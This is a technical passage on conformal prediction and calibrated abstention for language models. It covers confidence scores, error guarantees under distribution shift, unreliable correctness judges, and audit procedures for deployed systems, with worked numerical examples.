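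*Agreement* scores rely on repeated sampling. In one version from *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, the model writes a first answer by always choosing the most probable next token, then ten more with some randomness. The score is the number of these ten that match the first answer. This takes ten comparisons, whereas comparing all eleven answers with one another to find the one with the most support would take 55. Another version needs less computation. It lists the ten samples in a single prompt and asks the model how many match the first answer. The score is the average of the possible counts, weighted by the probability the model gives each, so it can fall between whole numbers.

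*Semantic entropy*, the score that COIN uses for open questions, is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of sampled answers with the i-th meaning. If seven of ten sampled answers are Canberra, two are Sydney and one is Melbourne, the entropy is 0.80. If all ten agree, it is zero. Entropy is computed for the question as a whole, so it is 0.80 whether the user is shown Canberra or Sydney, but the agreement score is seven out of ten for Canberra and two out of ten for Sydney.

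We can also ask the model to rate its confidence as a number, or ask it whether its answer is true and read off the probability of the word "True". Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) report in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* that such ratings tend to cluster on a few values, so they add a small random number to each rating to be able to set thresholds in between.

Finally, a *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer will be correct.

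| Score | Extra cost per answer | Errors that escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Option probability | None, but the question needs a fixed list of options | Wrong options with a high probability |
| Sequence likelihood | None, if the provider reveals token probabilities | Fluent falsehoods, and single doubtful words in long answers |
| Agreement or semantic entropy | About ten more answers, plus comparisons | Errors that the model repeats in every sample |
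| Stated confidence | One short query | Errors that the model also endorses when asked |
| Probe | Almost none, but training needs labelled answers and access to the model's internals | Errors unlike those in its training data |

### Errors that the model repeats

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these scores on four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, many of Qwen3-4B's answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of almost exactly zero, so entropy could not be used to separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

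Ties like these limit how low the selective risk can go. Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 60 of those are wrong. The strictest threshold that accepts anything accepts all 500, with an error rate of 12%. A target of 10% then cannot be met, and more calibration data will not help. Phillips and colleagues found a limit of this kind for Ministral-8B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. With entropy-based scores, the error rate did not fall to 15% at any useful acceptance rate. When they set thresholds for stricter targets, the error rate on test questions stayed well above the target.

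They then added a probe that reads the model's representation of the prompt. Its scores correlated only moderately with semantic entropy (0.34 to 0.54 on TriviaQA), so each could catch some errors that the other missed. Combining the two lowered the floor on BioASQ and improved the risk-coverage curve in most of the tests. Adding the probe did not reliably help semantic entropy meet its targets on MedicalQA, the hardest of the three datasets, perhaps because a probe is also harder to train when the model is often wrong.

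The best confidence score varied between models of similar size. Researchers often compare scores by their *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than the probe for Llama-3.2-3B (0.88 versus 0.81) but a lower one for Qwen3-4B (0.84 versus 0.89).

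Differences between datasets can be even larger. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared nine scores for Gemma-3-4B in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*. The table shows the AUROC of four of them on factual questions from Google searches (Natural Questions), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), science questions (SciQ) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

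| Score | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA | SciQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, averaged over tokens | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Trained geometric score | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

On TruthfulQA, semantic entropy did worse than chance, so the model tended to be more consistent when it was wrong. On GSM8K, none of the existing scores did much better than chance. The paper's own geometric score measures how strongly, and in which direction, the layers thought to store facts change the model's internal representation. This score had an advantage in the comparison because Xu and colleagues trained it on labelled answers from the same datasets, while the other scores in the table had no such training.

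### Answering or abstaining

Once a free-text answer has a score and a verdict, any of the earlier threshold methods can use them, as COIN, *LEC* and Conformal Alignment do. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* applies conformal risk control, so its main guarantee is marginal and covers the joint error, P(answered and wrong). The experiments used Google's Gemini Pro on 4,000 of the scheduling puzzles, which the model often answered at length. The table below shows the results with α = 0.10 and 3,200 calibration examples. The last column is the joint error divided by the acceptance rate.

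| Score | Abstained | Joint error | Error among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, ten separate comparisons | 11.2% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| Agreement, one query for all ten samples | 11.7% | 8.2% | 9.3% |
| Sequence likelihood | 21.9% | 8.4% | 10.8% |

With sequence likelihood, the system abstained almost twice as often and still made more errors per answer. All three versions met the limit on joint error, but with sequence likelihood more than 10% of the answers a user would see were wrong. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, sequence likelihood did about as well as agreement. The paper also tested high-probability bounds with δ = 0.05. With enough calibration data, the bounds designed for right-or-wrong losses gave almost the same results as the marginal method.

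Xu and colleagues argue that users care more about P(correct | answered), and aim to bound that instead. The user chooses an acceptance rate p, and the method sets the threshold at the matching rank of the n calibration scores. The guarantee on the acceptance rate is sound. It follows from the rank argument and needs no labels. Let c be the number of correct calibration answers and a the number that are both correct and accepted. The theorem then states that

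P(correct | answered) ≥ [a/(c + 1)] × (c/n) / (p + 1/(n + 1)).

In the running example with p = 0.60, the right side of the formula is about 92.8%. The observed share of correct answers among those accepted is 93.0%, so the formula makes almost no allowance for sampling error. The proof wrongly takes the probability of a correct answer to be c/n, which is only the share observed in this calibration set. It also treats a/(c + 1) as if it were fixed in advance.

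Suppose the score is useless, so that every answer is right with probability 0.80 whatever its score, and we choose p = 0.50 with 1,000 calibration answers. P(correct | answered) is then exactly 80%, but the formula gives a higher figure for about 47% of calibration sets. The formula's figure is therefore not a lower bound on the accuracy among accepted answers, though it is a good estimate and agrees with the paper's experiments.

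We can fix this when the draws are independent. The threshold depends only on the scores, so we can leave out the calibration answer that sets it and apply one Clopper-Pearson test at the full δ to the other accepted answers. In the running example, this certifies 91% accuracy with δ = 0.05.

Across the six datasets, the geometric score gave the highest average accuracy on answered questions, at 75.0%. A quarter of the answers were still wrong, which would be too many for most uses.

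### Removing doubtful claims

Refusing a whole biography because of one wrong date wastes everything else in it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead split an answer into separate claims, score each one, and delete those below a threshold. The threshold comes from split conformal prediction:

1. For each calibration answer, record the highest score of any false claim, or 0 if every claim is true.
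2. Sort these n numbers and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold.
3. In a new answer, keep only the claims that score above it.

Suppose nine calibration answers give 0, 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.80. With α = 0.20, the threshold is the eighth number, 0.60. If a new answer has claims with scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.30, the system keeps the first two. By the rank argument, the probability that the system keeps at least one false claim is at most 20%, averaged over prompts and calibration sets.

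The experiments used GPT-4, with 50 prompts from each of three datasets. Mohri and Hashimoto checked the claims by hand because they had found many errors in crowd-workers' labels. The best practical way to score a claim was to count how often it reappeared in five further samples, which worked better than asking GPT-4 for its confidence. On biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to 80%, and the system kept about half of the claims. On questions from Google searches, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the system removed a quarter of the claims. It removed most of one Romanian activist's biography, leaving little except his years of birth and death, his nationality and his occupation.

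With so few prompts, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points over 1,000 random splits into halves.

An empty answer counts as correct, so this guarantee resembles a bound on the joint error. If the filter deletes every claim in 40% of answers and leaves a false claim in another 10%, one in six of the non-empty answers contains a false claim. The guarantee also assumes that the model adds nothing when it joins the remaining claims into a paragraph.

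The guarantee is also marginal, so error rates can be much higher on some topics than on others. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, generated 8,516 biographies with GPT-3.5-Turbo and grouped them by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. They defined an error as more than three false claims in a biography, because the scores were too weak to require zero without deleting most of the text. With a single threshold, the error rate varied with the subject's popularity. They replaced it with the shared threshold formula that Gibbs and colleagues developed for overlapping groups. This brought the error rate close to the target in every group, because the filter kept more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones.

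Strict targets can leave very little text. When asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote four sentences, and filtering at a 90% target removed nearly all of them. One of the two remedies Cherian and colleagues offer is to learn a better score by combining four existing ones. On medical questions with a 90% target, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%.

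The other remedy lets the error level depend on the prompt. A model fitted on separate data predicts how far the system must relax the level to keep at least 70% of the claims, and the user sees the resulting probability that the answer contains no false claims. For the shingles question, this probability was 63%, and the system kept nearly the whole answer. The stated probabilities are calibrated within groups. For example, among prompts on one topic with a stated probability between 70% and 80%, the share of answers without a false claim matches the average stated probability, again averaged over calibration sets. On the medical questions, most of the stated probabilities were between 50% and 85%. Calibration does not establish whether a patient can use an answer that has a 63% chance of being free of errors.

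Deleting claims works badly when they depend on one another, as the steps of a proof do, so Emmenegger and colleagues select whole answers instead. They sample several answers, multiply the claim scores within each, and discard the answers whose product is below a calibrated threshold. The system then picks at random from the remaining answers and an "abstain" option with a small fixed weight. With ten samples and a weight of 0.05, it abstains 12% of the time if four answers remain, 34% if one remains, and always if none do.

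Like the selective risk, the expected loss here is not monotone. The method therefore calibrates on a monotone upper bound, so that the proof of conformal risk control applies. The expected loss is at most α on average over calibration sets, with abstentions counted as correct. In the reported tests on biographies and mathematics problems, the method gave more useful answers than filtering did with the same guarantee.

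### Sets of sampled answers

Ordinary conformal prediction tests every candidate label, which is impossible when the candidates are all possible texts. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds the prediction set by sampling. The system draws one answer at a time and adds it to the set if its quality score passes one threshold and its difference from the answers already there passes another. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set reaches a third threshold, or when it runs out of permitted samples. In the paper's example, the first two reports that a model writes on a chest X-ray mention findings that are not there, so the set has to include the third report, which is acceptable.

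The method chooses its three thresholds jointly, using *Learn then Test*. If the draws are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, at least a fraction 1 − ε of future sets contain an acceptable answer. If no combination of thresholds passes, the method returns none, and the user has to drop the task or relax the target.

Wang, Fan and Wang (2025), in *SAFER*, make this possibility central, since some questions will not yield an acceptable answer however often one samples. Their method has two stages:

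1. Find the smallest number of samples s for which the Clopper-Pearson limit on P(no acceptable answer among s samples) is at most α. If even the maximum number of samples fails, abstain.
2. Among the calibration questions that have an acceptable answer within s samples, use conformal risk control to set an uncertainty threshold. It removes doubtful answers from each set but loses every acceptable one with probability at most β.

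The first-stage search is valid at the full δ because it is equivalent to fixed-sequence testing from the maximum number of samples downwards. Adding samples cannot increase the number of failures, so if s samples pass, every larger number passes too.

The system abstains for a whole risk level at once. If the first stage fails, it answers no questions at that level. If the first stage succeeds, it samples answers to every question, including those the model has no chance of answering correctly. It needs another rule to decline particular questions.

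The paper states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final set has at most an α + β − αβ chance of lacking an acceptable answer. The second stage does not support this claim because it uses conformal risk control, which gives only a marginal guarantee. Vovk's exact binomial threshold could replace conformal risk control, with part of δ reserved for this stage.

The tests used five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On TriviaQA with α = β = 0.05, the combined limit on error was 9.75%, and average test error ranged from 7.7% to 8.9%. If the reported spread is the standard deviation between splits, the model with the highest average error exceeded the limit in about a quarter of splits, partly because of random variation in the test half. At β = 0.10, filtering cut Llama-3.1-8B's average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5, and the user still has to choose among them. On CoQA,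 Wang and colleagues report results for α = 0.25, where the combined limit is at least 28.75%.

### From prompt to decision

An answer-or-abstain system with topics as categories might work as follows. The numbers are invented and continue the running example, with α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05.

Before calibration, the developers fix everything that the calibration labels must not influence. They write a classifier that labels each prompt "general" or "medical" from its text alone. On training questions, they fit a score between 0 and 1 that combines the agreement among ten sampled answers with the output of a probe. Including the probe keeps answers with full agreement from all getting the same score. For each topic, they also choose the order in which to try the thresholds, starting with one that enough answers should pass.

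They then collect 1,000 new questions, 700 general and 300 medical, and a judge marks the model's answers. Testing each topic separately at 0.025 gives the same two thresholds as in the previous section.

| Topic | Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Chance of so few errors if the true risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.55 | 560 of 700 | 36 | 0.002 |
| Medical | 0.86 | 54 of 300 | 1 | 0.024 |

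A user asks which vitamin prevents scurvy, and the classifier labels the prompt medical. The model answers "vitamin C", all ten further samples agree, and the score is 0.93, so the system gives the answer. The next user asks for the highest safe dose of a drug for a small child. Seven of ten samples agree, and the score is 0.71. The system declines to answer and refers the user to a pharmacist, although it would have answered a general question with the same score.

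With probability at least 0.95 over the calibration draw, at most 10% of the accepted answers in each topic are wrong, for independent questions like those in the calibration set. A question's topic is the label the classifier gives it. If the classifier labels some medical questions as general, their errors count towards the general limit, and the guarantee does not limit the error rate among those questions.

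### Abstention without calibration

Most models already decline some questions without any threshold. One measure of this is the *guessing rate*, the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and declined questions.

On its calibration questions, the pipeline above gave wrong answers to 37 of the 423 questions it did not answer correctly, a rate of about 9%. This rate is neither the joint error nor the selective risk. If a model answers a share r of questions correctly and guesses on a share g of the rest, its selective risk is g(1 − r) / (r + g(1 − r)). The table applies this formula to three invented guessing rates and three values of r.

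| Guessing rate | Selective risk if right on 20% | If right on 50% | If right on 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 29% | 9% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% | 5.3% |

A model that guesses on 50% of the questions it can't answer may be more reliable per answer than one that guesses on 5%, if the questions are easy for the first model and hard for the second. A rate measured on one benchmark is weak evidence of the error rate on a hospital's questions.

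Calibration can start with the model's own refusals as the acceptance rule. Nobody tuned this rule on the calibration labels, so a single Clopper-Pearson test at the full δ is enough. With 42 errors in 600 answers, for example, the upper limit on the selective risk is again 9.0%. The certificate covers only one model with one prompt and one effort setting. If the limit is too high for the intended use, the developers can add a confidence threshold for the questions the model does answer and certify the new rule on fresh data.

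### From small models to current ones

The theorems hold for any model, so a threshold calibrated on a current model's answers has the same guarantee as one calibrated on the answers of a model with 3 billion parameters.

The measurements are less applicable to newer models. Phillips and colleagues tested only small models and caution that frontier models may fail differently. GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and the Gemini Pro of early 2024 were leading commercial models when researchers ran the filtering and abstention experiments, but they are far behind the best models of late 2026. Acceptance rates should now be higher for the same questions and target, because models that make fewer errors need to refuse fewer questions. Users will probably also want stricter targets. A model that gets 5% of questions wrong can meet a 10% error limit without abstaining, but to meet a 1% limit it must refuse at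 least 4% of questions, and certifying that limit takes at least 299 accepted answers without an error.

It is harder to predict how well the scores will rank a strong model's remaining errors. If better training mostly removes the errors on which samples disagree, the remaining errors will be ones that agreement and entropy cannot detect, but the opposite is also possible. Since the best score differed even among four small models, developers should compare scores on the model they intend to deploy, using data separate from the calibration set.

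Most of these tests also used questions with short answers. Current models often work as agents on tasks that take hours, where ten extra samples would require eleven times the compute. For such tasks, a probe or the model's stated confidence may be the only practical score, but on Gemma-3-4B the probability of "True" was close to useless on two of the four datasets above.

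## When deployment data or correctness labels differ from calibration

A certificate covers questions like those in the calibration set, answered by the same model and marked by the same judge. After deployment, the mix of questions can change, and developers can replace the prompt or the model. The judge may also have been marking answers incorrectly from the start. Some guarantees still hold despite some of these problems.

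### A different mix of categories

With a single threshold, the overall error rate depends on the mix of questions. If the medical share of accepted answers in the running example rises from 20% to 60%, the rate rises from 7% to

0.4 × 3.75% + 0.6 × 20% = 13.5%,

although the model has not become worse at either kind of question. The rate passes 10% once medical answers make up more than 38% of those accepted.

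Separate thresholds avoid this because each category's limit holds whatever the mix, but some categories are too small for a threshold of their own. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Bhattacharyya and Barber, 2024) describes how to adjust a common threshold for prediction sets instead, if we know how common each category will be in use. Each calibration example gets a weight equal to its category's share of future inputs, divided by the number of calibration examples in that category. With 700 general and 300 medical calibration questions, and 60% medical questions expected in use, a medical question counts 3.5 times as much as a general one. The threshold is the lowest score for which the calibration examples scoring at or below it make up at least 1 − α of the total weight. We don't need to know which category a new input belongs to, but the guarantee holds only on average over the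 new mix.

Coverage can fall slightly below 1 − α. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) uses the same weighting for groups of labels and corrects the shortfall by lowering α by the largest weight of any single example. With ten equally weighted labels, the rarest of which has 20 examples, that weight is 0.1/20 = 0.005, so α drops from 0.10 to 0.095.

### Different inputs, same relation to the labels

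The inputs can also change within a category, for example if patients start to ask longer questions. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends conformal prediction to this case.

Their method weights each calibration example by the *density ratio* w(x), which is how common its input is in deployment divided by how common it was in calibration. Suppose we see all n + 1 examples but do not know which one is new. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, an example with a weight of 2 is twice as likely to be the new one as an example with a weight of 1. The rank argument therefore still works if we replace counts with weights. We include the new input's weight and treat its score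 as infinite.

The nine calibration scores from earlier gave a threshold of 0.62 at α = 0.20. Suppose questions like the two with the highest scores, 0.62 and 0.85, have a weight of 2, and the rest have a weight of 1. A new question with a weight of 2 brings the total weight to 13. The scores up to 0.62 have 9/13 of the weight, which is less than the required 80%, and those up to 0.85 have 11/13, so the threshold rises to 0.85. If the new question has a weight of 3, all nine scores together have only 11/14 of the weight, or 79%, so the prediction set must include every option.

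The guarantee is marginal and requires the true density ratio. In practice, we can estimate the ratio by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from deployment inputs. This needs no correctness labels. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of coming from deployment, that input's weight is p/(1 − p).

Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with five features and a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting restored coverage to 90.8% with the true ratios and 91.0% with estimated ones. Coverage varied more between trials with weighting, because unequal weights reduce the effective size of the calibration set. A common rule of thumb, (Σw)²/Σw², gives an effective size of about 700 for the 1,000 questions weighted for 60% medical use.

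Errors in the weights can lower coverage. Bhattacharyya and Barber quote a bound by Lei and Candès, which says that coverage falls by at most half the average absolute difference between the true and estimated weights when both are scaled to average 1. An average difference of 0.2 could therefore lower coverage by up to ten percentage points. The weights are much harder to estimate well for text than for five measurements, and no weighting helps with a kind of question that never appeared in calibration. If only a few known features have changed, such as topic and language, estimating the ratio for those alone is easier.

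Bai and Jin apply the same weights to SCoRE. Its bounds on the joint error and the false discovery rate still hold in finite samples if the density ratio is known. If the ratio is estimated, the bounds hold only asymptotically, as the estimate approaches the true ratio. With adjusted weights, they also hold asymptotically when the weights are wrong but the model that predicts the expected loss is right.

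### Drift of any kind

The relation between inputs and labels can change too. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, derive a limit on the resulting loss of coverage without any assumption about the data. We choose a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration example in advance, usually with higher weights for recent examples. Then

P(set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢdᵢ,

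where w̃ᵢ is wᵢ divided by one plus the sum of the weights. The distance dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole sequence changes if we swap example i with the new one. It is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference in the probability of any event, and is zero for exchangeable data. For independent examples, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of example i and the new example.

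Suppose each example has 0.99 times the weight of the next one. If the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 with each example, coverage falls by at most two percentage points. After a sudden and complete change, coverage falls by at most 0.99ᵏ once we have k new labelled examples, which is 37 points after 100 examples and 5 points after 300. Reducing the weights of older examples faster would lower this limit sooner but make the threshold less stable.

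Barber and colleagues tested conformal prediction on Australian electricity data with a coverage target of 90%. The ordinary method covered 85.2% of outcomes, and weighting recent data more heavily raised this to 89.0%. When they shuffled the data, the ordinary method covered 89.9%, so the shortfall came from the order of the data.

The distances are usually unknown, so the formula shows how the loss depends on drift but rarely gives a reliable number. The same loss also matters more when the target is strict. A loss of two percentage points raises a permitted error rate of 10% to 12%, but it triples a permitted rate of 1%.

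*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the approach to conformal risk control, which can limit the joint error. A similar calculation shows that, for a fixed threshold, if the joint distribution of inputs and correctness shifts by a total variation distance d, the selective risk rises by at most d divided by the new acceptance rate. With d = 0.03 and 60% of questions accepted after the shift, a certified selective risk of 10% could rise to 15%.

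### Adaptive conformal inference

If the true label arrives after every prediction, the system can correct itself. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error level α with a working level αₜ, which they update after each prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the label and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.10 and a step size γ of 0.005, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

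When the working level falls below 0, the set contains every label and cannot miss. When it rises above 1, the set is empty and must miss. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which limits how far hits and misses can get out of balance. Over T predictions, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

With α₁ = 0.10, the limit is 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 after 10,000. This limit holds with certainty for every sequence of data.

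Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock market volatility. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, coverage with a fixed level fell far below 90% during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's coverage, averaged over 500 trading days, stayed close to the target.

The long-run average guarantees little about any particular prediction. The misses can all follow a sudden change, or all fall on medical questions rather than general ones. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds that hold over shorter periods, even when the size of the shift is unknown.

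### New prompts, new models and missing labels

A new prompt or model changes the probability of a right answer to the same question, so reweighting the questions does not restore the guarantee. The old guarantee no longer applies, even if the new model is better on average, because the same confidence score may correspond to a different error rate. In tests by Salem and colleagues, a new prompt almost tripled one model's error rate at the old threshold.

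Developers can usually reuse the calibration questions, though. They run the new system on them, have the judge mark the new answers, and certify a new threshold. This is valid if the new model was not trained on the calibration questions, nobody used them to choose the new prompt or model, and they still resemble the questions asked in deployment.

Labels from real use are often incomplete. Users may report wrong answers, but nobody checks the answers that the system withheld. This is a problem for adaptive conformal inference, which needs a label at every step. Labels for accepted answers are enough to check whether a stricter threshold would be safer, since it would accept a subset of the same answers, but not whether a looser one would be safe.

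We can adapt the update to this case. For scores between 0 and 1, raise the threshold by γ(1 − α) after a wrong accepted answer, lower it by γα after a right one, and leave it alone after a refusal. The threshold rises only after the system has answered, so it never exceeds 1 by more than γ. If each label arrives before the next question, the error rate over N accepted answers is at most

α + (1 + γ − starting threshold)/(γN).

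With a starting threshold of 0.80 and γ = 0.005, the excess is at most 4.1 percentage points after 1,000 accepted answers. But if the threshold passes 1, the system withholds every answer and receives no more labels, so it never resumes answering. To avoid this, an operator can have experts mark a random sample of the withheld answers without showing them to users.

### When the judge is wrong

All these methods treat the judge's verdict as the truth. If the judge catches only three quarters of the wrong answers and never marks a correct answer wrong, a reported error rate of 10% means a true rate of 0.10/0.75, or 13.3%. In the running example, the upper limit of 9.0% on the error rate for the top 600 answers becomes 12.0%. To keep the true rate below 10%, the developers would have to certify that the error rate by this judge's verdicts is below 7.5%.

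A judge that also fails right answers can have the opposite effect. If it passes 25% of wrong answers and fails 5% of right ones, the reported rate is

0.75R + 0.05(1 − R),

where R is the true rate. A reported 10% then means 7.1%. The judge's error rates must come from accepted answers, because a judge may be worse at spotting confident mistakes than obvious ones. This is especially likely if the judge is a language model with the same misconceptions as the model it marks.

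### The text-to-SQL study

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measures this problem for models that translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Developers usually mark a query as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query on one database. But two queries with different meanings can return the same result by coincidence. A stricter test also requires the results to match on each of 24 to 59 more databases with the same structure.

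The study used four models and 508 questions. Each model wrote 50 queries per question, and the confidence score was the share of queries in the largest group that returned the same result. Liu and colleagues used conformal risk control, with correctness labels from the single database, to limit the joint error to 10%. They averaged the results over 200 random splits of the questions into calibration and test halves. On the test questions, the joint error was between 9.5% and 10.0% when measured with single-database labels, but between 13.0% and 20.0% when measured with the stricter test.

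Two SQL experts then judged 1,028 distinct answers from two of the models, without seeing either test's results. The table shows the joint error of the same certified systems under each standard.

| Standard | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Single database, as in calibration | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Stricter test | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| Experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

Since the systems also refused some questions, the error rate among accepted answers was higher still.

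The stricter test passed too many answers from one model and failed too many from the other. The experts found errors in 15% to 18% of the answers it passed, but in only about 37% of those it failed. One reason is that some reference queries are wrong. For example, the reference query for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward searches for his name in lower case, but the database stores it with capitals. The query returns nothing, so both tests mark the right phone number as an error. In a separate audit, experts' judgements implied that about 17.5% of the questions have a defective reference query.

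The expert figures come from one benchmark and one set of generated answers per model. Some questions were too vague to judge, and for those the table uses the stricter test's result. Under every alternative Liu and colleagues tried, the figure from the single database was still 6 to 12 percentage points below the experts' figure.

The choice of test also affected the comparison of confidence scores, because scores based on agreement looked better when the same test both grouped the queries and marked the answers. For XiYan-32B, grouping by the stricter test improved the AUROC by 8.3 points when measured against that test's labels, but by only 1.5 points against the experts' labels. The same could happen with free text if the same language model is used to check both whether sampled answers agree and whether the final answer is right.

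### What an operator can check

The most direct check is to have experts mark a random sample of accepted answers. With 100 answers and a 10% limit on the error rate, four or fewer errors certify the limit at δ = 0.05. Sixteen or more are good evidence of a breach, because that would happen only 4% of the time if the true rate were exactly 10%. Five to 15 errors are inconclusive. Even with a true rate of 7%, only about one audit in six would find few enough errors to certify the limit.

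Each category needs its own audit sample. The system with separate thresholds gave 560 general answers and 54 medical ones, so a random sample of 100 would contain only about nine medical answers. Operators can also track the acceptance rate in each category without labels. A sudden change is a reason to audit early, but a stable acceptance rate does not show that the error rate is stable.

Frequent audits increase the chance of a false alarm. With a true error rate of 10% and an alarm threshold of 16 errors, monthly audits would raise at least one false alarm in 39% of years. Raising the threshold to 20 errors lowers this to about 2%, but it also lowers each audit's chance of detecting a rise in the error rate to 20% from 87% to 54%. A larger sample reduces false alarms and improves detection.

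It helps to decide in advance what each kind of change requires:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| More questions from one category | Keep separate thresholds, but recertify a single common one |
| New kinds of question within a category | Label a fresh sample and recertify |
| New prompt, model or effort setting | Rerun the calibration questions, mark the new answers and recertify |
| Judge found to be unreliable | Have experts mark the calibration answers again and recertify |
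| Audit shows a breach | Stop answering in that category until a new threshold passes |

Each new certificate has its own chance of being wrong. With twelve certificates a year at δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 60%. Dividing δ by twelve keeps that chance to at most 5%, but raises the minimum number of error-free accepted answers needed to certify a 10% error limit from 29 to 53.
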